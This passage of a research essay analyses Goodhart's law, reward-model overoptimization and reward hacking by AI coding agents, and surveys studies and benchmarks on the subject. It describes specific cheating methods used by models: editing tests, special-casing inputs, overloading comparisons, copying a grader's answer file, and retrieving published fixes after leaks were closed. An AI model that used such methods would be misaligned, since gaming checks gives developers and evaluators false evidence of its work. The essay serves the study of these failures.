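|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain its ten points with almost no divergence by producing an extremely high-scoring response once in 100,000 times. The other 99,999 responses are like the base policy's, so true utility barely changes if it is light-tailed. The same construction works for a gain of any size, so the proxy score can be as high as we like while true utility is no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

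Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result if they are independent of true utility, and true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. Relaxing the KL penalty then makes true utility rise without limit. Suppose an option's total score is extremely high. If true utility and error both follow bell curves, the most likely explanation is that both are large, but if only the error is heavy-tailed, it is that the error is huge and true utility is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a system that selects options above a threshold, so the problem isn't limited to KL divergence.

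Selecting for independent noise is regressional Goodhart by definition, but the usual reassurance that further selection still helps holds only if the noise is not too heavy-tailed.

The theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores consistent with light tails. In one test, they searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, with a divergence of about 13. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, and its experiments use deliberately added heavy tails. Neither result rules out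 rare, enormous errors that nobody has found yet.

### When a proxy turns harmful

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how selective we can be before a proxy stops helping. They measure the correlation between proxy and goal among only the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if that correlation falls to about zero, so further optimization is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so further optimization is harmful.

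If a proxy has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its errors follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top scorers stays high until we select roughly the best one in 50 billion. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. In this case, lowering the overall correlation to 0.9 raises the threshold to about the top half.

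The correlation turns negative because, under a power law, options that need a larger error to reach the threshold also overshoot it by proportionally more on average. Suppose true utility lies between 0 and 1, and we accept only options that score at least 2. An option with a true utility of 0 needs an error of at least 2 to qualify, while one with a true utility of 1 needs an error of at least 1. With the exponent El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots, qualifying options with a true utility of 0 score 3.3 on average and those with a true utility of 1 score only 2.7, so a higher score tends to indicate lower true utility.

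So far the error has been independent of the goal, which limits the damage. If we select for true utility plus independent noise of any kind, better options are at least as likely to qualify as worse ones, so average true utility can't fall below what random choice would give. Selection can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where stricter selection on a proxy makes the average true utility of the selected options fall without limit. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true utility, but their tails are heavier for worse options. The highest scores therefore come from terrible options with very large errors.

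They also simulated a recommender that adjusts its content to a user's feedback. Its designers test settings on a model of the user that underestimates how quickly he gets hooked on what he has already seen. Over 100,000 settings, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, the same as in Garrabrant's example. The best setting had a true score of 56,539, while the setting with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a feedback loop can produce this kind of error without anyone choosing it.

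Dependence between the goal and the error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied a goal and an error that both follow bell curves and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, average true utility keeps rising with stricter selection, even though the correlation among the top scorers falls to zero. They call this case *benign*. Garrabrant's bell curves, before he adds the circle, are an example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives the same factor of 0.8.

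In the second case, large errors occur mainly when true utility is small, and the error is heavy-tailed overall. Stricter selection drives true utility to its minimum, and faster when the tail is lighter. For instance, if the score threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, making the tail lighter by one power cuts expected true utility by roughly another factor of ten. So the rule that heavier tails are worse doesn't hold when the error depends on true utility.

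A footnote by Kwa and colleagues gives an example without a heavy tail. True utility follows a bell curve. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad options, but for middling ones, with utility between −1 and 1, it has a bell-shaped error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of utility. Options that score above 1 have an average true utility of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling options with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. By my calculation it rises back towards 1, but either way it stays well below the utility of the very good options.

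### Overoptimizing a learned reward

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a decline can occur in a language model. The model gives one of three responses, producing the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third scores highest because the reward model is partly responding to a spurious feature that this response has in abundance. Over the language model's ordinary output, the correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88.

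*Best-of-n* sampling means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Applied to this model, it gives the following results.

| Responses drawn | Chance of ending with the third response | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.41 |

In extremal Goodhart, a response found by the search can count as "extreme" just because responses of its kind were rare when somebody checked the proxy. Its score needn't be enormous. Here, the bad response scores only 0.02 more than the good one.

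Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real models. Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true utility. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

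The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the gold score R well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first term describes the early gains, and the second describes the eventual losses. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

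Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher peaks. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Switching to a language model with 6 billion parameters barely changed where the peak came. A KL penalty made training stop earlier along the curve but didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

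Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful, so the optimization of general-purpose AI needs a limit on principle. A forecast was possible in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but only because the gold model could score as many responses as needed. A developer who can't measure true utility during optimization has no curve to extrapolate, and the tail results give her good reason not to assume a particular shape.

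### Evidence since 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true utility. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

The largest recent version of the experiment is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they used up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true utility can't exceed

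σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true utility among responses and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, allowing more divergence doesn't raise this ceiling. More data does, but very slowly. If the gain were simply proportional to √log M, using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, would raise it by only about 40%.

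A curve in √log M closely fitted the measured peaks, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well. These results cover the height of the peak but not how far true utility falls after it. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and their gold model is a stand-in for people.

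A rise followed by a fall is one of several possible shapes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this pattern an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that their analysis depends on stated conditions and also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The simplest exception is a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount, because it still ranks the responses perfectly and selecting by it does no harm.

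Immediate decline is roughly what happened in a recent experiment with a legal-reasoning model, described in *Better Call Reward* (2026). During early training, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.33 |

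With only 84 questions, the first drop could easily be chance. The result for the full 476-step run is much stronger. Of 320 held-out questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only four changed the other way. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

This is good evidence that optimizing a learned or designed reward can do serious harm, but it isn't a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because the correlation between reward and accuracy was near zero through most of training. The tiny KL divergences also suggest that KL doesn't reliably measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues had warned that a well-aimed change could alter behaviour a lot with little KL divergence.

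### How much of the decline is extremal

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Garrabrant's categories. In their experiments, the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, as does the α term of the gold score. They attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the β term, and hence most of the decline. They give the example of a proxy that learns to reward longer answers, which were better in its training data, and continues to do so when length no longer helps.

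The data support part of this. If true utility follows a bell curve and the error is independent bell-shaped noise, true utility rises on average in fixed proportion to the score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true utility, for instance, true utility rises by 80% of any increase in the score. Noise of this kind can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall.

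Something else must therefore cause the decline, and the curves alone don't identify it. Independent noise with a heavy tail could bring true utility back down to its starting level, but not below it. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true utility is more likely, since they found mostly light tails in the reward models they tested. They suggest that responses with large errors may tend to have features people dislike. But they tested open models, not OpenAI's, and acknowledge that OpenAI's could have heavy-tailed errors. In the legal experiment, accuracy ended far below where it started, so independent noise can't explain that drop.

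The early shortfall isn't purely regressional either. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look the same as regressional Goodhart in their data. An example of causal Goodhart is when long answers are usually better only because informative answers tend to be long. The fitted β term is also present from the start, so some of the shortfall before the peak may be extremal.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, if a proxy gave each response the best estimate of its true utility that the comparisons support, average true utility would equal the average score for any policy, and optimizing harder would never lower it. True utility can therefore decline under harder optimization only if the proxy overrates some responses relative to the evidence. Responses unlike those in the training data are obvious candidates, which makes Gao and colleagues' interpretation plausible.

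A more direct test would be to collect new comparisons from the optimized model and retrain the proxy on them. If the proxy failed because the responses had moved outside its training range, the new data should correct much of the error, whereas ordinary noise would remain. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their constants stayed the same between rounds, dividing the same total distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score and leave the α term unchanged. They didn't run that experiment, so the division between extremal and regressional losses remains an interpretation of the curves.

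## Coding agents told not to cheat: what a prohibition changes in current systems

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Developers can train one without a reward model, because tests can score its work. They give the agent a copy of a software project with a known bug, then check its work with tests that the bug causes to fail. They want a correct fix and use passing tests as a proxy for it. The agent can pass the tests by fixing the bug, but it can also edit the tests, write code that recognizes them, or look up the fix that the project's programmers later published. Researchers call these other routes reward hacking, or cheating.

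If somebody forbids one such exploit, the agent may stop cheating, carry on regardless, or move to a similar exploit. Only a move to a similar exploit is a nearest unblocked strategy, and it is harder to demonstrate than it looks. Suppose an agent does 100 runs before a ban on editing tests and 100 after it, with these invented results:

| | Edits the tests | Writes code that recognizes the tests | Doesn't cheat |
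|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| After, if it stops | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| After, if it carries on | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| After, if it switches | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Code that recognizes the tests appears in every row, but the ban caused some of it only in the last row. Showing that a ban caused a workaround therefore requires showing that the workaround became more common after the ban, not just that it was present.

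An instruction such as "do not edit the tests" leaves the exploit available, and using it still produces a passing score, so the instruction works only if earlier training has made the model obey. Changing the environment can remove the exploit itself, as when Lenat moved part of Eurisko's code out of its heuristics' reach. This works even on a disobedient model, but the model may still be inclined to look for another exploit.

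A training penalty lowers the reward for an exploit while the model is still learning, so it can change the model's inclination to use it. But as with the penalties in Arbital's happiness example, any exploit the developers miss still earns its full reward. Penalizing the visible signs of misbehaviour can also teach a model to hide it. Developers can instead repair the reward, for example by correcting a faulty test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes this from repairing the environment, but treats the boundary as fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

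### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. It uses 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench, with tests altered by a language model. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different answer to the same question. An agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

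The puzzle experiments used four prompts, all of which included the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". Prompt A, the loosest, also asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. Prompt B left out the request to pass the tests. Prompt C asked the model to point out flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. Prompt D, the strictest, told the model to stop when it found a flawed test and added, "Do NOT try to carve out the code to pass the tests."

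The table gives cheating rates on conflicting tests for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For the bugs, the looser prompt resembled B and the strict one was adapted from D.

| Tasks | Model | Looser prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Bugs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Bugs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

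The ban on modifying tests can't explain the fall in cheating on the puzzles, because it was in every prompt and the models had no tools for editing files there. Prompt D also banned the whole category of fitting code to the tests and gave the models permission to stop. GPT-5 seems able to identify that category well enough when the task is a single function, but nearly the same wording did little to reduce cheating on bugs in large projects.

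Some of the difference may come from the set-up, which kept sending failed submissions back to the model even though the prompt had told it to stop. When Zhong and colleagues gave models an honest way to end the run, by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting bugs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

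Not every pass is a deliberate breach. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one-off bugs, a higher share than of those with conflicting tests. A single wrong test is easier to mistake for a real requirement than two tests that contradict each other. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

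They sorted the successful cheating into four kinds:

- *Editing the tests.* Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed what a test demanded and added a comment explaining why the new version was right.
- *Special-casing.* The code checks for the exact input that a test uses and returns the answer the test expects.
- *Recording extra state.* The code counts how often a test has called it, so that it can answer the same question differently the second time.
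- *Overloading comparisons.* GPT-5 replaced an ordinary error code with an object that counts as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

On the conflicting bugs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests, which the prompt forbade, in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. In more than 14% of their own cheating cases, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods: editing tests, special-casing, extra state and overloaded comparisons. The last three keep to the letter of the ban, so they look like nearest unblocked strategies. But every prompt contained the ban, so there is no rate without it for comparison, and GPT-5 might have overloaded comparisons just as often if the ban had been absent.

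Making the tests read-only comes closer to the comparison we need. It worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing tests, so that model can't have replaced every edit with an equally successful trick. Special-casing and overloaded comparisons continued, but Zhong and colleagues don't report whether they became more common. They enforced the restriction by restoring edited tests before scoring, so part of the drop in cheating may have occurred because models still edited the tests but the edits no longer worked. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

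*The Verification Horizon* (2026) records a purer case of an agent following only the letter of a rule. The agent acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then added a new file to the folder that held them. This is consistent with a nearest unblocked strategy, but one observation isn't enough to establish that the restriction prompted it.

Outside coding, the results are similar. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, including one where a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced gaming substantially, as did letting them give up, but neither eliminated it.

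### METR's measurements of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also affects tests that outsiders use to measure a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that models including o3 had cheated on its research-engineering tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite one example in which a model replaced the function that measures time, which misled the scorer.

A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. It hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, for instance, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate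 depends heavily on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of the estimates robust, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

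METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies the task disallows, so a written rule doesn't always stop the model. METR doesn't report separate cheating rates for tasks with and without such a rule, but it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat.

### Closing an exploit in the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the best evidence that models stop cheating when an exploit is removed. It tested 13 models on long tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. In the baseline environment, agents could access grading scripts and other task data, as in many public benchmarks. Asked to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 did the work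 honestly.

Across all models and tasks, a set of such repairs cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the exploit count is right, substitute exploits replaced at most a small part of what the repairs blocked.

However, the count depends on fixed rules for detecting known kinds of exploit, which might miss a new substitute. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had passed and found no missed exploits. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out substitution. The true rate of missed exploits in such runs could still be as high as about 6%, nearly the total exploit rate before the repairs.

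Exploits also became more common when honest work took longer. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same exploits available, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier. The results may be compatible. No honest solution could pass Zhong and colleagues' altered tests, so a harder task didn't make cheating more attractive relative to honest work, and it could make cheating itself more difficult.

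Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, came closer to testing substitution. They ran three open models on two sets of real programming tasks, once with internet access and once without. They had already removed later versions of each project from its local history, which would have contained the fix. Without the internet, an agent could still recall the published code from its training or search the machine for a newer copy. Three language models judged whether each run contained an attempt to get hold of the solution, and whether it succeeded. These are the results under the default prompt, as percentages of runs:

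| Tasks and model | Attempted, online | Attempted, offline | Succeeded, online | Succeeded, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7 | 58.7 | 43.8 | 25.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 34.0 |
| DeepSWE: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.1 | 86.7 | 17.4 | 24.0 |
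| DeepSWE: GLM-5.3-Flash | 55.5 | 56.6 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSWE: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.6 | 73.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The attempt rate hardly changed, but this alone doesn't show that the models switched methods. Failed downloads count as attempts, so a model that only repeated the blocked method would produce the same rate. The offline successes are better evidence, because they can't have come from the internet. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the models still succeeded in about a quarter to a third of offline runs. In some of those runs, though, they might have used memory or local files even if the internet had been available.

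With internet access, 17.4% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's runs on DeepSWE succeeded by a shortcut of any kind, so at most 17.4% succeeded through memory or local files. Without internet access, 24.0% succeeded through memory or local files. Successful shortcuts that didn't need the internet therefore became more common, as a nearest unblocked strategy requires. But the difference is only about 22 runs out of 339, and it is the only rise in six comparisons, so it could be chance. The share of runs in which a shortcut helped to solve the task stayed at 7.7%.

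This result is the closest any study here comes to measuring substitution directly, which would mean counting each kind of exploit before and after someone blocks one of them. None of the studies set out to do that.

Instructing models not to look up solutions reduced attempts far more than cutting off internet access did. The default prompt neither allowed nor forbade lookups, so models that tried them weren't disobeying an instruction. Ludwig and colleagues then told models to work only from the project provided, without upstream sources, later versions, memorized solutions or local caches. Attempts fell to between 9.4% and 14.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and to between 0.9% and 10.3% on DeepSWE. Successful shortcuts also fell, so the models didn't just switch to another source that the judges recognized. With internet access, GLM-5.3-Flash's pass rate on SWE-bench Multilingual dropped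 from 87.7% to 75.3%, almost exactly its offline rate without the instruction.

The remaining rates are uncertain because human annotators who checked runs by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual agreed with the judges in only 77% to 89% of cases under the strict instruction. But even if every disagreement were an attempt the judges missed, the model's rate would still have fallen from 90% to below 40%. The fall is therefore real, and it followed an instruction that named a range of sources instead of only the most obvious one.

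### Models that keep looking

A model may still search for leaked solutions after the leaks are closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed later versions of the code, cut the internet connection, and ran nine models three times each on 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Nearly every model searched for an existing solution on at least some tasks. The models typically made an honest attempt first. When they got stuck, they looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted versions in its internal storage, and then for copies elsewhere on the disk.

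In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that a published fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it tried a close substitute, looking for other branches of the project that might contain the fix. Finding none, it worked out a solution from the code, as the task intended. Gui didn't run the same tasks with the leaks open, so he can't show that closing them made the later kinds of search more common. He thinks models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. If so, repairing a test environment afterwards stops the exploit, but models will still tend to search for answers.

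Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was to look up installed packages while fixing a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in earlier ones.

An audit by the coding company Cursor seems to conflict with that conclusion. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The results may differ partly because the studies counted different things. Gui treats listing a project's full history as ordinary work, but that command can reveal the fix if the environment leaves it accessible. A model might therefore use an answer it comes across but not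 search for one that isn't there.

### Patches during training

A model has more opportunity to replace a patched exploit during training, because it can be rewarded for a new one it discovers. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest account. It starts with a known leak, where a project's local history still contains the future fix. In later stages of reinforcement learning, "many new ways of reward hacking" appeared. Agents reconnected the local copy to GitHub or downloaded the history with other commands.

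These methods look like close substitutes, since they obtain the same fix by another route. Agents need network access to install software and read documentation, so the developers left it on. They blocked any command that combined a link to a project with a word for network access, and told the agent why. After inspecting runs by hand, they judged that the cheating had effectively ended. But they don't report a rate for each exploit, and a rule that matches particular words would miss a copy of the fix under a different kind of link.

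Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a similar experience. One training run's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. The developers easily found and fixed the main exploit, but they list others, including searching the web for reference solutions.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi tried to find the substitutes before the model could. The developers had a separate "hack agent" attack the training environments, closed the leaks it found, and ran it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit. This is a sensible answer to the widening policy space that Arbital describes, provided that the model in training doesn't become better at finding exploits than the hack agent. It doesn't seem to have removed the inclination to search, since MiMo-V2.6-Flash still looked for answers on several tasks in Gui's sealed environment.

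A model inclined to cheat doesn't always benefit from cheating. The environment used to train *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepted attempts to look up solutions and returned a warning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction, the model's performance fell slightly. They think it had never learned to use such look-ups well, so cheating worked less well for it than ordinary problem-solving. Blocking a cheat early can thus prevent a model from becoming good at it, even if the model still tries.

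These patches all changed the environment, whereas Cursor describes a training penalty for its coding model, Composer. At first, its developers discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

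Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor calls this a "subtler version" of the problem. Both tricks avoid a bad score by producing nothing to score, so the second would be a close substitute for the first if penalizing the first had led to it. But Cursor doesn't say which trick appeared earlier, and Composer might have learned to ask the questions anyway. Comparing how often it asked them before and after the first trick was penalized would show whether it switched.

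## How the three failures differ, overlap and lead to one another

Comparing a system's behaviour with and without a ban, as Composer's case requires, is one of three tests that tell the failures apart:

- *The ban test.* Did the system choose the harmful option only because somebody had forbidden a better-scoring one? To check, lift the ban and see whether the system drops the option. If it does, and the forbidden option did the same harm, the option is a nearest unblocked strategy.
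- *The limit test.* Does the option lie at a limit of what is feasible? To check, loosen the limit and see whether the choice moves with it. If it does, and the designer didn't have that extreme in mind, this is edge instantiation.
- *The range test.* Did the proxy track the goal in ordinary cases and part from it where the search led? To check, compare the two in both places. If they agreed in ordinary cases and the search then carried the proxy out of its range, this is extremal Goodhart.

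The limit test should be whether something the designer cares about has gone to an extreme, as diversity and well-being do when they fall to zero. Reaching any limit at all is too broad a test, because nearly every optimum lies at one. Even the recommender's best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), uses the whole budget.

### The tests applied to the earlier cases

In the table, "unknown" means that the record doesn't settle the answer.

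| Case | Ban test | Limit test | Range test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline: hanging up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helpline: recorded message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dantzig's vinegar | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Bouillon cubes, then bran | Yes, but a different harm | Yes | Unknown |
| Molasses in place of bran | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Stigler's diet, flour and potatoes | No | Yes | No |
| Tiny smiley faces | No | Yes | Yes |
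| People altered to be easily satisfied | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Cauldron: first flood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cauldron: flood by helper machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cauldron: machines that keep it full | No | Yes | Yes |
| Happiness: heroin | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Happiness: cocaine and later plans | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Chess queen on the left edge | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Eurisko's 1981 fleet | No | In part | No |
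| Eurisko's self-sinking ship | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Heuristic that claimed credit | No | No | Unknown |
| Bisphenol S in receipts | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender maximizing A + B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Happiness without beauty | No | Yes | Depends on the start |
| Department maximizing publications | No | Yes | Yes |
| All values included, wrong weights | No | Depends on the budget's shape | Depends on the start |
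| Railway junction | No | No | Yes |
| Spike in an agent's values | No | Depends on its position | Yes |
| Two bell curves in a circle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seven-foot basketball player | No | No | No |
| Robert Wadlow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sugar | No | No | Yes |
| Rare, enormous reward errors | No | Unknown | Yes, because of noise |
| Simulated recommender, hooked user | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Model with three responses | No | No | Yes |
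| Gao and colleagues' language models | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Legal-reasoning model | No | Unknown | No |
| Claude models editing impossible tests | No | No | No |
| GPT-5's overloaded comparisons | Unknown | No | No |
| o3 copying the grader's answers | No | No | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash's offline shortcuts | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next's new downloads | Probably | No | Unknown |
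| Composer's invalid commands | No | No | Unknown |
| Composer's clarifying questions | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Many of the clearest answers come from thought experiments, whose authors decided what the system would do. These clarify the definitions but aren't evidence of how often each failure happens. The real coding agents have the most unknowns. Their unknowns in the ban column remain because no study was designed to measure substitution.

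The answer to the range test is unknown for Dantzig's menus. Dry weight may well track fullness among ordinary dinners, but he never measured fullness. In the experiments with impossible tests, the answer is no, because Zhong and colleagues altered the tests so that passing stopped indicating a correct program before the models had searched for anything.

The range test also has a limit in principle. Maier and colleagues argue that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization always leave some gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, they say, we can't tell the harmless ones from those that will cause a collapse under strong optimization. If so, the range test can diagnose a failure only after it has happened.

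### Each failure without the others

The switch to bisphenol S in receipts is a nearest unblocked strategy, but not edge instantiation or extremal Goodhart. A receipt coated with bisphenol S isn't extreme. No measure stopped working either, because the manufacturers wanted paper that prints and nobody had used that as a measure of cashiers' health.

If a prison governor actually served Stigler's diet, it would show edge instantiation alone. The cost is at its minimum, and the quantities of nearly all of the 77 foods are zero. The diet isn't a nearest unblocked strategy, because nobody has banned a better-scoring menu. Extremal Goodhart is also absent, because lower prices never went with more enjoyable meals and the governor never thought they did.

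The language model with three responses is an example of extremal Goodhart without the other two failures. Its reward model was reliable over ordinary output, but a harder search selected the worst response. Nobody had banned anything, and the response wasn't at the limit of any quantity. Sugar is a real example, since people eat far more of it than is good for them, but not as much as they possibly could.

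A harmful choice can also fail all three tests. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Goodhart's Curse* describes ten actions whose values an agent can only estimate. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average. But an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about 90% of the time, because only their estimates can have errors large enough to stand out. Its choice is worth about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for a random choice.

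No ban or limit is involved, and the estimates were only weakly related to the true values from the start. This is a severe form of regressional Goodhart, in which the worse options also have noisier scores. Someone who finds that none of the three labels fits should therefore check how noisy the scores are before concluding that the proxy is sound.

### Forbidding an extreme

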